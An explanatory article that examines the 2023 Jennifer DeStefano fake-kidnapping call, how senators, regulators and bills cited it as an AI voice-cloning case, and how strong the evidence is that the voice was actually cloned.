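# The Jennifer DeStefano call as evidence in the debate over AI voice cloning

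## What happened on the call and what is on record

Jennifer DeStefano, of Scottsdale, Arizona, answered a phone call in January 2023 and heard what she took to be her 15-year-old daughter crying for help. A man then said he had kidnapped the girl, and he demanded a ransom. The daughter was safe on a ski trip, and DeStefano paid nothing. She told the story to a local television station in April and to a US Senate subcommittee in June, and it became one of the best-known examples of fraud by voice cloning, in which software trained on recordings of a person generates new speech that sounds like that person. DeStefano believes that scammers cloned her daughter's voice, but no public finding has established that they did. The call itself is not in doubt, because another mother reported it to 911 while it was still going on, and the police have the audio of her report.

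### The call

DeStefano's written statement to the Senate, *Abuses of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is the fullest account of the call. Some details, including the time, come from Karimi's April 2023 CNN report, *‘Mom, these bad men have me’*.

At about 4:55 p.m. on Friday, 20 January, DeStefano had just parked outside a dance studio where a younger daughter had a rehearsal. Her husband was in northern Arizona with the 15-year-old, who was training for a ski race. DeStefano nearly ignored the call because it came from an unknown number, then answered on speaker in case it was a doctor or hospital.

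DeStefano heard a girl sobbing and saying "Mom". She assumed that her daughter had taken a minor fall and asked what had happened. "Mom, I messed up," the voice said, still crying. DeStefano asked again, and a man told the girl to lie down and put her head back, which made DeStefano think of a stretcher on the mountain. Then the voice cried that bad men had her and begged for help, and the man came on the line. He said that if DeStefano called the police or told anyone, he would drug the girl, assault her and leave her in Mexico. DeStefano could still hear pleading in the background.

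DeStefano muted the phone and ran into the studio screaming for help. One mother went outside to call 911, and another began ringing the family on the younger daughter's phone. The man demanded $1 million, then lowered it to $50,000 when DeStefano said she did not have it. The mother who had called 911 came back in and said the dispatcher knew of a scam that used AI to replicate a relative's voice. DeStefano did not believe this was one, because she had recognised the crying as well as the voice. She asked for wiring instructions, but the man refused, saying a transfer could be traced. He said he would pick her up in a white van with a bag over her head, and that she and her daughter would both die if she did not bring all the money in cash.

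DeStefano stalled by muting and unmuting the phone, hoping the police would get there first. Meanwhile, the other mother reached DeStefano's husband, who found the daughter in bed. DeStefano did not believe this either until she spoke to the girl by phone and asked her repeatedly whether it was really her. She then confronted the man, who kept insisting that he had her daughter, and hung up. By most accounts, about four minutes had passed.

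### Virtual kidnapping and voice cloning

The FBI calls this kind of scam virtual kidnapping. The caller claims to hold a relative, whom nobody has taken, and demands a ransom. He has to frighten the victim into paying before anyone can locate the supposed hostage, so he forbids contact with the police or the family and keeps the victim on the line. *‘I’ve got your daughter’*, Campbell's report for the Phoenix stations KPHO and KTVK, was the first to carry DeStefano's story. It quotes an FBI agent, Dan Mayo, who lists a caller's refusal to let the victim talk to a spouse among the warning signs.

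Virtual kidnapping is older than voice cloning. Karimi reports that callers have used generic recordings of people screaming, and an FBI spokeswoman told her that families lost an average of $11,000 per case. No figures exist for how many people receive such calls. In the week when DeStefano's story first aired, a mother in Prescott Valley, also in Arizona, told deputies that a man had phoned to say he had kidnapped her 8-year-old daughter at a bus stop. The Yavapai County Sheriff's Office wrote in *YCSO WARNS PUBLIC OF KIDNAPPING SCAM CALLS* (2023) that he put "what sounded like a little girl" on the line. That caller also tried to get the family to bring him the money. So the van and the cash in DeStefano's case were not unique to it, though they seem odd because the FBI describes wire transfers, cryptocurrency and gift cards as the usual methods of payment.

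By early 2023, anyone could buy a voice-cloning service online. The software came already trained on many people's speech. The user uploaded a short recording of the target, and the program extracted the features that set that voice apart, such as pitch, timbre and accent. The user then typed or spoke a sentence and got back audio of it in the target's voice. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Karimi that less than a minute of audio was enough for a reasonably good clone and that the software cost as little as $5 a month. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University told Campbell that the minimum was three seconds. He added that a sample of someone's normal voice would not necessarily let him clone how that person sounds when upset, which matters because the call consisted largely of sobbing.

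### The evidence by kind

Nearly all of the narrative comes from DeStefano herself. She has told it many times, first to Campbell, then on Good Morning America's *Mom warns of hoax using AI to clone daughter's voice* (2023), then to CNN, the Senate and others. The core details stay the same: the sobbing, the man's threats, and the drop in the ransom demand from $1 million to $50,000. That consistency is a good reason to think she reports what she heard. The phone was on speaker, so other people could have heard some of the call. She says that mothers in the studio heard the man's threats and that her younger daughter heard the screams. Neither Campbell nor Karimi quotes any of them on what the voice sounded like.

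In her written statement, DeStefano attributes about twenty words to the voice, most of them at the start of the call. After that, the man would not let her speak to the girl, and she heard only cries behind him. In a later Fox News interview, *Arizona mom terrified AI kidnapping scam tried to lure her*, she described "an interactive conversation" and a back-and-forth. The two descriptions are compatible, since she asked questions and the voice spoke after them. But the exchange was short, and "I messed up" would fit as a reply to almost any question a worried parent might ask.

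The 911 audio is the only evidence that does not depend on anyone's memory. The Scottsdale Police Department gave it to CNN, and Karimi quotes from it. The other mother tells the dispatcher that a woman has come in with "a kidnapper on the phone" who wants a million dollars and will not let her talk to her daughter. DeStefano shouts in the background that she wants to talk to her daughter. The dispatcher answers at once, "So that is a very popular scam," and asks whether the callers want gift cards. The recording establishes that the call took place, that the first demand was for $1 million and that DeStefano's fear was real at the time.

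The 911 call gives less support to the claim about AI. DeStefano has said repeatedly that 911 raised the possibility of a cloned voice; she told KGUN 9, a Tucson television station, that the service had "started to tip us off" to an AI scam. The passages Karimi quotes don't mention AI, and the question about gift cards would fit any impostor scam. Karimi quotes only a few lines, so the dispatcher may well have brought up AI elsewhere in the call. Even then, she would have been describing a type of scam she had heard of, because she had no way of knowing whether the voice on DeStefano's phone was cloned.

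No account mentions a recording of the scam call itself, and this is the largest gap in the record. The only audio in the coverage or the testimony is the 911 call, which was made on a different phone, and nobody reports hearing the sobbing voice on it. A listener's impression is not enough to confirm forensically that a voice was synthetic. That requires a recording, account or payment records, seized equipment or an admission. DeStefano sent no money, so there is no payment to trace, and the reports mention no suspect and no arrest. A later Good Morning America piece left open "who or what" had been on the other end of the line.

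The public has only DeStefano's account of what the police told her, because none of the reports includes the department's version. According to her Senate statement, when she called to pursue the matter, they treated it as a prank call. They said such calls happened often and she was probably not in danger, though they could not guarantee it. They offered to have an officer phone her, but the officer's number would also show as unknown, and she did not find that reassuring. They went no further because, they said, no one had been kidnapped and no money had changed hands.

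### Where the accounts differ

Most of the discrepancies are small. Campbell's local report has the daughter "upstairs in her room", which sounds like the family home, but it also says she was out of town skiing, so the room was presumably wherever she was staying. Karimi places her at a ski resort 110 miles away. Karimi, Campbell and KGUN 9 all give about four minutes for the call or for the search, while 3TV/CBS 5's *Scottsdale mom testifies about ‘terrorizing’ AI scam* gives five. The Daily Wire's *Mom Tells Senate Terrifying Story Of Ransom Plot Using AI* dates the call to April, evidently because the story came out that month.

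The daughter's presence online matters more, because a cloner would have needed a sample of her voice. There are three versions:

| Source | What it reports |
|---|---|
| Karimi | A private TikTok account and a public Instagram account with photos and videos from ski races |
| KGUN 9 | Private accounts with pictures only |
| The Daily Wire | No public accounts, but interviews for school and sports |

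If Karimi is right, a stranger could have found video of the girl, though not necessarily video in which she speaks. If KGUN 9's version is right, her own social media accounts contained nothing to clone. The interviews could be another source. DeStefano told Karimi that she could not work out how anyone had obtained the voice, and wondered whether her daughter had once said hello when answering a silent call. Nobody has identified a particular clip as the source.

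Accounts also give different impressions of whether anyone was investigating. In April, Mayo told Campbell that "the FBI is looking into these people", referring to scammers of this type in general, and Karimi wrote that law enforcement had not verified whether AI was used, which would be true even if nobody had tried. A reader could easily have taken either remark to mean that the case was open, but DeStefano's own account suggests otherwise. She told KGUN 9 that officials had said little could be done. By June, she recalled that the Scottsdale police could not investigate because there had been no crime, according to MeriTalk, a government technology site that reported from the hearing. The police most likely never opened a substantial inquiry into this call, which would also explain why there has been no progress since April 2023 on whether AI produced the voice.

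Some reporters presented the voice cloning as certain. Campbell's report says the voice was "just a clone created by artificial intelligence". Gizmodo's *Mom Recounts ‘Terrorizing’ Deepfake Kidnapping Scam in Gripping Testimony* calls it an AI-generated deepfake, meaning audio, images or video that AI has made or altered so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Neither report cites a test, a recording or an official.

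### What DeStefano told the Senate

Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia invited DeStefano after the local report spread widely, according to 3TV/CBS 5. On 13 June 2023 she appeared before the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Human Rights and the Law, which he chaired, alongside a computer scientist, the head of a digital rights group and a journalist who writes about Chinese surveillance. The witness list in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2023) describes her as "Victim of AI Deepfake Kidnapping / Extortion Scam", so it presented AI's involvement as fact before she testified. The published hearing record is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2023), S. Hrg. 118-40.

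DeStefano also passed on what friends and neighbours told her when she asked around after the call. One mother had a call in which her son, who was safe in class, seemed to identify himself by his unusual nickname. DeStefano's mother heard what sounded like DeStefano's brother asking for money for a hospital bill, noticed that the wording was not his, and hung up. That call fits the family emergency scam, in which the caller poses as a relative who needs money at once. These stories are second-hand and mostly anonymous, and not all of them are evidence of cloning. DeStefano said that some of the voices belonged to young children who had no phones and appeared nowhere on social media. If so, it is hard to see where a scammer would have found a sample.

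DeStefano wanted calls like this one to carry consequences, but her written statement names no bill, penalty or agency. She objected that "this form of terror remains unpunishable" and said she had wondered, while still on the line, whether she would have to let the men abduct her before there was an offence to pursue. She also warned that AI left "uncontrolled, unguarded and without consequence" would wear away people's ability to trust a familiar voice. The Independent's *Mother testifies about fearing her daughter was kidnapped after AI voice scam* summarised this as a request for legislation to regulate AI and punish its misuse. She did not ask Congress to stop the technology. According to MeriTalk, she told the senators that she did not want to "speak horribly negative about AI", and mentioned education and access to specialised medicine as uses that gave her hope.

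## How lawmakers and regulators used the case

Senators named DeStefano at two hearings in 2023 and in a floor speech, each time as the target of an AI scam. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, warned the public about voice cloning and ran a contest to find defences against it, but did not mention her in its documents on either. Some of those documents describe scams like hers, but this is weak evidence that her case influenced them, because virtual kidnapping and family emergency scams were both familiar before her story came out. The best-known bills on AI copies of people's voices arose mostly from other concerns, such as robocalls and performers' control of their own likenesses.

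### The June 2023 hearing

The Judiciary subcommittee's hearing on 13 June covered AI and human rights in general, including facial recognition, elections and Chinese surveillance. DeStefano's call was the only incident that the chairman, Jon Ossoff, described in his opening statement, which his office published in full in *Sen. Ossoff Convenes Hearing on Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Human Rights*. He introduced her as the target of "a scam using a deepfake of her 15-year-old daughter's voice". Both his introduction and the witness list presented the use of AI as settled.

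Ossoff told 3TV/CBS 5 that there could be "no clearer example" of the threat, and that the case would show his colleagues that the danger was not a hypothetical one that only engineers could grasp. He said that what happened to DeStefano "should be a crime", but did not propose a specific offence. He promised to look into what happens when people report such scams, and expected Congress and state legislatures to consider changes to the law.

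Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the subcommittee's senior Republican, used the case to support two different legal changes. At the hearing, according to Gizmodo, she said it proved the need to extend stalking and harassment laws to online spaces, although the case involved an ordinary phone call. The next day, in a floor speech printed in the Congressional Record as *Artificial Intelligence* (Blackburn, 2023), she told the Senate that scammers had used AI to clone the girl's voice and had tried to extort $1 million with "this manufactured recording". She then discussed China's AI ambitions and called for a national data privacy standard, which would govern how companies collect and share personal information.

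MeriTalk reports that Ossoff and the policy experts at the hearing also wanted a federal privacy law, as a first step against harms from AI. But such a law would be relevant to DeStefano's call only if the scammers had cloned her daughter's voice from data that a company had collected or shared, and nobody has shown that they did.

The expert witnesses made more specific proposals. Aleksander Madry, a computer scientist at MIT, wanted AI developers to watermark what their systems generate by embedding a signal that reveals its origin. He and Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy & Technology, also wanted Congress to encourage companies to build better detection tools, though Madry called detection a game of "cat and mouse" in which attackers stay ahead. Givens added that police should have such tools to respond to cases like DeStefano's. There was no recording of DeStefano's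 call, however, so police could not have used the tools on it. According to Courthouse News, Madry also suggested requiring companies to label consumer products that use AI and to provide a way to report misuse.

Givens disagreed with Ossoff, at least in emphasis, about whether the law had a gap. In her written statement, *Testimony of Alexandra Reeve Givens* (2023), she argued that prosecutors could already charge people who use AI in scams with fraud, extortion or harassment, and that victims could sue, for example for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She asked Congress to check how well existing law covered the new harms and then fill any gaps. On this view, DeStefano's difficulty may have been that the police did not act, and a new offence alone would not have changed that.

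Givens also warned against broad bans on generated media. People alter voices and images for many legitimate reasons, including parody, film and music, and she expected heavy restrictions to raise First Amendment problems. Most of her statement concerned facial recognition and elections. She mentioned scams that imitate a familiar voice in only part of one sentence, citing a March 2023 magazine article that predated public reports of DeStefano's story. So DeStefano's testimony gave the hearing a vivid example, but Givens, at least, had not built her proposals around it.

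The law firm Crowell & Moring took a similar view of the hearing as a whole. Its client note, *U.S. Senate Hearing on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2023), described Congress as "a hammer in search of a nail" on AI regulation. According to the note, senators discussed biased algorithms and the liability of social media companies as well as deepfakes, and Blackburn cautioned against a pause in AI development because China might pull ahead.

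### Gary Schildhorn and the Senate Aging Committee

DeStefano's story came up in the Senate again on 16 November 2023, at a Special Committee on Aging hearing on AI and fraud (*Modern Scams*, 2024). The chairman, Bob Casey of Pennsylvania, named her as one of six people who appeared in a video about their experiences. He said his staff had prepared for the hearing by speaking to people whom "bad actors using AI" had scammed or nearly scammed. Hers was the only kidnapping story in the video. In the others, a relative had supposedly been in a car accident or needed bail.

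The victim who testified in person was Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer whose call came almost three years before DeStefano's. *Testimony before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* (Schildhorn, 2023) describes how he was driving to work in February 2020 when a caller who sounded like his son rang in tears. The caller said he had crashed into a pregnant woman's car and been arrested, and that a public defender named Barry Goldstein was representing him. "Goldstein" then called and gave Schildhorn a number for the court. A man who answered as the courthouse confirmed the arrest and said the judge had lowered bail to $90,000, of which Schildhorn would have to pay a tenth. "Goldstein" offered to post the bond if Schildhorn sent him the $9,000 through a kiosk, which turned out to be a bitcoin kiosk, and said he was leaving for the airport in two hours.

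Schildhorn was already driving to the bank when he thought to call his daughter-in-law. Soon afterwards his son appeared on a video call, unhurt.

Like DeStefano, Schildhorn was certain of the voice, which he said had his son's exact cadence. He inferred the use of AI by asking himself how the scammers could have obtained the voice, and wrote that cloning was "the only conclusion I can come up with". When Casey introduced Schildhorn to the committee, he left out that qualification and said Schildhorn had heard "a voice clone of his son". Cloning tools were less advanced in 2020 than in 2023, so Schildhorn's inference needs at least as much caution as DeStefano's.

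Schildhorn's case left an investigator far more evidence than DeStefano's, although it would not necessarily have revealed how anyone produced the son's voice. DeStefano had one call from an unknown number. Schildhorn had phone numbers and text messages, and when he told Goldstein that he could not find him in a well-known directory of lawyers, Goldstein promptly sent him a fake entry. After the Philadelphia Inquirer ran the story, Schildhorn heard from dozens of people who had lost money, and he told the committee that many of them had also dealt with a "Barry Goldstein."

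The Philadelphia police told Schildhorn that they would not get involved because he had lost no money, which is close to what DeStefano says the Scottsdale police told her. The FBI said that it knew of the scam, but that the callers used untraceable phones and nobody could recover a bitcoin payment. When a senator asked whether anyone had ever tracked Goldstein down, Schildhorn replied that as far as he knew the scam was still running. The two accounts are better evidence of how little help the target of a failed scam can expect than of how often scammers clone voices.

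Mark Kelly, a senator from DeStefano's state, took up this point. AZPM's *Kelly warns Congress on the dangers of AI scams* (2023) reports that he described her call and the police's answer, then said, "To me, that still seems like a crime." He wanted scammers who use AI voices to face consequences even when nobody pays. Schildhorn suggested a civil remedy, comparing the scam to intentional infliction of emotional distress, for which courts can award damages for suffering as well as lost money.

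Kelly's argument depends mainly on the threats and DeStefano's fear, and there is good evidence for both. It would therefore still hold if the voice were found to be an actor's, but it would no longer be an argument about AI in particular.

Others at the hearing responded differently. The senior Republican, Mike Braun of Indiana, responded to the video by announcing a Medicare fraud bill that would alert patients to suspicious billing for medical tests and equipment. He also worried that excessive regulation would stifle AI. Steve Weisman, a lawyer who writes about scams, said regulation was essential but scammers might ignore it. He wanted regulators to focus on helping people check whether what they see and hear is authentic.

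### The FTC and the FCC

The FTC's best-known warning about voice-cloning scams came out before DeStefano's story did. GBH's *That panicky call from a relative* (2023), published on 22 March, reports that the agency had issued it that week. The FTC (2023) asked readers to imagine a panicked grandson who has wrecked a car and is in jail. It said that a scammer "could use AI" to clone a relative's voice from a short clip posted online, and told people to call the relative back on a number they knew. The alert cites no confirmed case of voice cloning.

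The FTC had already held a workshop on voice cloning in January 2020. On 16 November 2023 it announced the Voice Cloning Challenge, a public contest for ways to protect people from misuse of the technology. The Aging Committee played DeStefano's video the same day, but the FTC did not connect the two events in its documents. The FTC asked for ways to keep unauthorised users away from cloning software, detect a cloned voice during a call, or check a recording afterwards, and it offered $25,000 to the winner.

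FTC staff screened the entries and could send up to twenty to a panel of three outside judges. Half of the marks were for whether an idea would work in practice. Another 30% were for how well it would hold up as the technology and the scammers adapted, and 20% for putting the burden on companies and not on consumers. In April 2024 the FTC announced four winners:

| Entry | Submitted by | How it works |
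|---|---|---|
| AI Detect | OmniSpeech, a small company | Software in apps and devices uses AI to pick up subtle differences between real and synthetic speech |
| DeFake | Ning Zhang, Washington University in St. Louis | Adds distortions that people cannot hear to voice samples, which makes the voice harder to clone accurately |
| OriginStory | A small team including Visar Berisha | Sensors in the recording device measure signals from the speaker's throat and mouth along with the sound, then mark the audio as human |
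| Voice Cloning Detection | Pindrop Security | Analyses incoming calls in two-second chunks and flags likely clones |

The first three shared $35,000. Pindrop received recognition but no money, because the rules reserved the cash for individuals and organisations with fewer than ten people.

The FTC's material on the contest describes the general kind of scam that DeStefano reported. The FTC's contest page says criminals can target families with "fraudulent extortion scams", and an FTC blog post explains that callers posing as a relative used to need an excuse for not sounding quite right. Neither names her or mentions a kidnapping. A Gizmodo journalist connected her case to the FTC, noting in a report on her testimony that the agency was looking at how to use existing law against AI fraud.

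In July 2024 the FTC submitted a summary of its work to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone networks and had opened an inquiry into AI and unwanted calls. The *Comment of the Federal Trade Commission* (2024) says that scammers "already are using" voice cloning, and gives grandparent scams and fake calls from company executives as examples. It also notes that opinions vary widely on how well detection works. It does not mention DeStefano, and none of the enforcement cases it lists involves a cloned relative. Those cases concern children's voice recordings, home security cameras, facial recognition in shops and dubious investment schemes. By then the FTC had banned the impersonation of businesses and government agencies, and was proposing to extend the ban to the impersonation of individuals.

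The FCC had already made its main decision in February 2024, when it ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a 1991 law that generally requires callers to get a person's consent before using an artificial or prerecorded voice. The ruling followed robocalls in January that used a fake version of President Biden's voice to urge New Hampshire voters not to vote in the state's primary. Jessica Rosenworcel, who then chaired the FCC, mentioned the extortion of family members among the uses of AI voices in robocalls, but she was describing the scam in general, not referring to DeStefano.

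Arizona officials also described the scam in general terms. The Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Warns of the Danger of Artificial Intelligence Voice-Clone Scams* tells residents that scammers "appear to be using" cloned voices, which is more cautious wording than most senators used. It advises families to agree on a secret word but does not mention DeStefano, although hers was the best-known case in the state.

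### Federal bills and state laws

The QUIET Act is the federal bill closest in subject to a scam call. Representative Eric Sorensen of Illinois introduced it in January 2024. It would make robocallers disclose at the start of a call that they are using AI to imitate a human, and would double the maximum penalties for using AI to impersonate someone with intent to defraud or cause harm. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and Sorensen reintroduced it later that year.

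The other two are likeness bills, which would give people rights over digital copies of their voice or appearance. María Elvira Salazar of Florida and Madeleine Dean of Pennsylvania introduced the No AI FRAUD Act in the House in January 2024. It would have made a person's voice and likeness a form of property and let people sue anyone who copied theirs without permission. Its findings cite an AI-made song that imitated Drake and The Weeknd, a fake dental advertisement featuring Tom Hanks, and fabricated intimate images of high-school girls in New Jersey. That bill also lapsed in January 2025. Salazar and Dean have since backed the House version of the NO FAKES Act.

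Of the likeness bills, the NO FAKES Act has the most obvious personal link to DeStefano, because Blackburn leads it in the Senate with Chris Coons of Delaware. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reports that it would give people a property right over AI-generated replicas of themselves and set up a system for taking down unauthorised copies. Its sponsors were still trying to get it passed when the Judiciary Committee held a hearing in May 2025.

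Blackburn's own remarks suggest that she wrote the NO FAKES Act in response to artists rather than to DeStefano's 2023 testimony. At a November 2024 hearing on AI fraud, recorded by Hendrix (2024) in *Transcript*, she sorted AI's effects into good, bad and ugly. She brought up the act when she spoke of songwriters and entertainers who wanted help. Scams were the "ugly" part, and to address them she called for better public awareness and, again, an online privacy standard.

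Tennessee's ELVIS Act also came out of the music business. State law already protected names and likenesses from unauthorised commercial use, and since July 2024 the act has extended that protection to voices. A 2024 bill in Arizona, DeStefano's home state, proposed to treat AI as a weapon when someone uses it to commit a crime. This was much closer to what she had asked for, and the bill appeared a year after her call. A connection is plausible, but the place and timing do not establish one.

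### Later citations

By late 2024 the kidnapping call had become a stock example that speakers could use without naming a victim. John Hickenlooper of Colorado, who chaired the November hearing that Hendrix recorded, said scammers "have cloned the voices of loved ones" and used the clones to beg for ransom. He may have had DeStefano in mind, but he cited no specific case. He listed five AI bills he hoped would become law, on subjects such as research, audits, content labels and intimate images.

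A clearer reference came in July 2025, when the consumer group Public Citizen sent a statement to a House Judiciary subcommittee for a hearing on AI and crime. Public Citizen (2025) refers to a "well-publicized case" in which a woman in Arizona heard "a voice that she believed was her sobbing daughter". A footnote citing Good Morning America's report on DeStefano confirms that she is the woman. This description of the voice is more accurate than Ossoff's or Blackburn's. But it directly follows a sentence about scammers who use AI to clone relatives' voices, so a reader would take her case as an example of AI voice cloning.

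Public Citizen used the call to oppose a moratorium on state AI laws, a use of the case that had not come up in 2023. Some members of Congress wanted to stop states from enforcing those laws for ten years. The Senate had just voted 99 to 1 to drop the idea, but supporters planned to bring it back. Public Citizen argued that any such moratorium would be reckless when criminals were already using AI. It also wanted developers held liable when their tools enable crimes, particularly if they had failed to take reasonable precautions.

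DeStefano's call was one of many examples in the statement, and some of the others were weaker. One was the claim that police from New York to Los Angeles had warned of virtual kidnappings with cloned voices. Its New York source is a CBS report from January 2015, years before voice-cloning services became available to the public.

More recent victims have since taken the role DeStefano played in 2023. The Senate Special Committee on Aging's *The AI Deception Machine* (2026) lists Deborah Del Mastro of California, "Victim of AI-Enabled Scam", as a witness for a July 2026 hearing. Kelly, who had wanted tougher consequences after hearing DeStefano's story, has introduced the Aging with AI Act with the committee's Republican chairman, Rick Scott. The bill would support research into how older people use AI and its risks and benefits for them, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Kelly's *At Senate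 Aging Hearing, Kelly Highlights Legislation He Introduced to Protect Seniors*.

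## Was the voice made with AI?

In April 2023 Karimi reported that law enforcement had not verified whether the callers used AI, and no public finding has followed. The evidence doesn't rule out a voice clone, someone crying into the phone, or a stock recording of a crying girl. Someone crying into the phone is probably the most likely, because it would have required neither a sample of the daughter's voice nor software that could produce convincing sobs in January 2023.

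### How the caveat disappeared

Campbell's local report, the first on the call, stated the cloning as fact, as did the headline of Popular Science's *A mom thought her daughter had been kidnapped* a few days later. Cuthbertson (2023), *AI clones child's voice in fake kidnapping scam*, was more careful in its text than in its headline. Karimi stated the doubt outright, but by the Senate hearing in June it was mostly left out again. In July, Green and Weintraub (2023), *Experts warn of rise in scammers using AI to mimic voices*, included a single "allegedly". *Incident 537* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, has "allegedly" in its description but no similar qualifier in its title.

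| Source | Wording |
|---|---|
| Campbell, April 2023 | "just a clone created by artificial intelligence" |
| Popular Science, April 2023 | "it was just AI mimicking her voice" |
| Cuthbertson, April 2023 | "appears to have used artificial intelligence" |
| Karimi, April 2023 | "believes scammers cloned her daughter's voice" |
| Senate Judiciary Committee witness list, June 2023 | "Victim of AI Deepfake Kidnapping / Extortion Scam" |
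| Gizmodo, June 2023 | "actually an AI-generated deepfake" |
| Courthouse News, June 2023 | "a convincing clone, generated by artificial intelligence" |
| Green and Weintraub, July 2023 | "had allegedly used artificial intelligence" |
| AI Incident Database, undated | "allegedly using AI voice synthesis" |

Part of the confusion comes from the word "fake". According to the AI Incident Database, the voice "was proven to be fake once her daughter's safety was confirmed". The daughter's safety proves that she was not the girl on the phone, but not how the callers produced the voice, since an actor could also have faked the sobs. Courthouse News likewise went straight from the husband's reassurance to stating that the voice was a clone.

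Cuthbertson also wrote that police were still investigating, which does not fit DeStefano's account of what they told her.

### The sceptics

Doubts about the AI explanation appeared within days of the first report. In April 2023 a user of Skeptics Stack Exchange, a site where people ask for evidence about popular claims, asked *Are scammers using AI voice cloning to fake kidnappings?* (2023). The user accepted that the scams were real but doubted that they involved AI. To the user, finding audio of a particular child and making software sound terrified seemed like a lot of trouble when a generic clip and the power of suggestion would be enough. The user also complained that the news reports "just repeat the victims' claims".

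A commenter called FluidCode suggested that the voice was a recording of an actor who sounded similar, adjusted in pitch. Another, Andy Gee, disagreed, writing that free software could clone a voice from five seconds of audio and let a scammer speak through it in real time. Nobody had posted an answer by November 2023.

The security company Malwarebytes presented both sides in *Is AI being used for virtual kidnapping scams?* (14 April 2023). It granted that a mother should be good at spotting an imitation of her own child, since even professional impersonators tend to give themselves away. But it also asked why virtual kidnappers would bother to copy a voice if the victim would believe them anyway.

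That objection is weaker than it looks, because a clone need not fool everyone to be worth using. One that persuades a few more parents could easily pay for a $5 monthly subscription. The research is a greater burden, because the scammer has to find a recording of a child speaking, identify her mother and get the mother's number. That takes much longer than dialling strangers until someone with a daughter picks up.

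Adam Levin, a former consumer affairs director for New Jersey, devoted a podcast episode to the case. The episode's page, Loud Tree Media's *Jen Destefano Gets a Phone Call that Would Panic Any Parent*, lists a deepfake, "a really good actor" and a prank as possible explanations. It says most scams don't need AI, but includes a caution from Travis Taylor, who appears on the show, that AI may be better than people think. The page leaves the case unresolved.

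### Clone, actor or recording

DeStefano's recognition of the voice is the main evidence for a clone. She has been consistent about it and bases it on the crying as well as the words. She told Karimi that her daughter is "not a wailer" or a screamer, but someone who tries to contain her feelings, and then said, "That's what threw me off. It was the voice, matching with the crying." This could mean that the sobs had her daughter's restraint, which a stock recording of a screaming child would be unlikely to match. It could also mean that DeStefano was frightened to hear such a restrained girl sob so hard. If so, the crying was out of character and is weaker evidence that the voice copied her daughter's.

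DeStefano's younger daughter, Aubrey, who was 13, also believed that the screams were her sister's. Her belief is weaker evidence than a second witness's would normally be. DeStefano says she was already shouting for help when she ran into the studio, so Aubrey probably knew whose screams they were supposed to be when she heard them.

DeStefano, too, had a particular person in mind. She had answered the call in case her daughter was hurt, so when a girl sobbed "Mom", her daughter was the obvious person it could be.

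The voice spoke only about twenty words, and none of them was specific to the family. In the lines that Karimi and The Daily Wire quote, neither the voice nor the man uses the girl's name. A scammer who had found her online and copied her voice would very likely have known her name, and using it would have made the threat more convincing. This is only modest evidence against a clone, because he may have had a reason to leave the name out, or he may have used it and DeStefano didn't mention it.

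The short exchange at the start of the call doesn't show which explanation is right either. A live actor could have answered questions most easily, but the replies were so generic that a scammer could also have played a series of clips, either generated with AI or taken from a stock recording.

Cloning the girl's voice would also require a sample, preferably of her crying. Arizona State computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told Campbell that cloning captures inflection and emotion better with a larger sample, and that with three seconds of someone's upset voice "all bets are off". The ski-race videos and interviews a scammer might have found could well contain speech, but they are unlikely to include her sobbing.

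### What the software could do in January 2023

Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the strongest technical reason for doubt. He told Karimi that, as far as he knew, the software of the time could not clone a voice with a wide range of emotions, such as that of a terrified child. But he would not rule it out, and said that a cloned scream might be "around the corner" or already exist without his knowledge. He accepted that voice-cloning scams were happening, and said in the same article that criminals were already using the tools.

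Speech-to-speech conversion, which already existed, might have got round the problem. In this technique, a person performs the lines and software changes the sound of the voice while keeping the delivery. Fortune (2021) described how a company called Respeecher used it to carry over more emotion and inflection than cloning from typed text did. With such a tool, an accomplice could have sobbed while the software made the voice sound like that of DeStefano's daughter.

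But the scammers would still have needed a sample of the girl's voice, and the article describes professional work for film and advertising. It doesn't show that a phone scammer could get the same result, including sobs, two years later.

The timing makes the technical evidence hard to interpret. *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023), a research paper from that July, dates the "dramatic breakthroughs" in voice synthesis to 2023. According to the paper, the most striking was software that could copy a voice absent from its training data, using a few seconds to a few minutes of audio. In March, Fortune (2023) quoted Farid as saying that cloning had needed a lot of audio even a year earlier, but that 30 seconds from a TikTok video was now enough. DeStefano's call came on 20 January, in the middle of this change. A capable clone was possible by then, but the technology was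 new, and older scam methods were cheap and already worked.

Voice-cloning tools have improved a great deal since the call. According to *The Terrifying A.I. Scam That Uses Your Loved One's Voice*, Farid had concluded by early 2024 that "we've now passed through the uncanny valley", the stage at which an imitation is close enough to life to seem eerie. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* that synthetic voices could at times convincingly mimic a person's emotions as well as their identity. Software on sale in 2026 can probably produce a clone that cries. How plausible DeStefano's explanation is depends on what a scammer could buy or download in January 2023, though it may seem obvious to someone who hears such a clone today.

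### Parents who were convinced without a clone

Virtual kidnapping calls fooled parents long before voice cloning was cheap. Malwarebytes points to a 2018 CNBC article on such calls, in which every victim was convinced that the voice belonged to the relative the caller named. The supposed hostages included teenage sons, young daughters and men in their thirties. FBI spokeswoman Siobhan Johnson told Karimi that a distraught parent often won't question whether the voice is really their child's.

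One recorded case shows that the voice may not need to do much to convince a parent. AARP's 2022 podcast episode *The Virtual Kidnapping of a Gymnast* tells the story of Sheratan Johnson, a mother whose phone recorded her calls for work. A man told her that he had her daughter in a van, and she then heard a voice say something like "Mommy, Mom".

Johnson thought the voice might be one of her children's but "just wasn't quite sure". She still withdrew money and sent it to an account in Mexico, then went to her mother-in-law for more. By coincidence, her youngest daughter's gym had warned parents the day before about a strange van in its car park, and she connected the van with the call. Her ex-husband drove to the gym and found the girl there.

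Johnson's doubt confirms that a scammer doesn't need a good likeness to get paid. But DeStefano reported no doubt, even when another mother told her during the call that it was a scam. Her certainty is some evidence that the voice was cloned if Johnson's reaction is typical of calls without a clone, but very little evidence if the reactions of the people in the CNBC article are typical.

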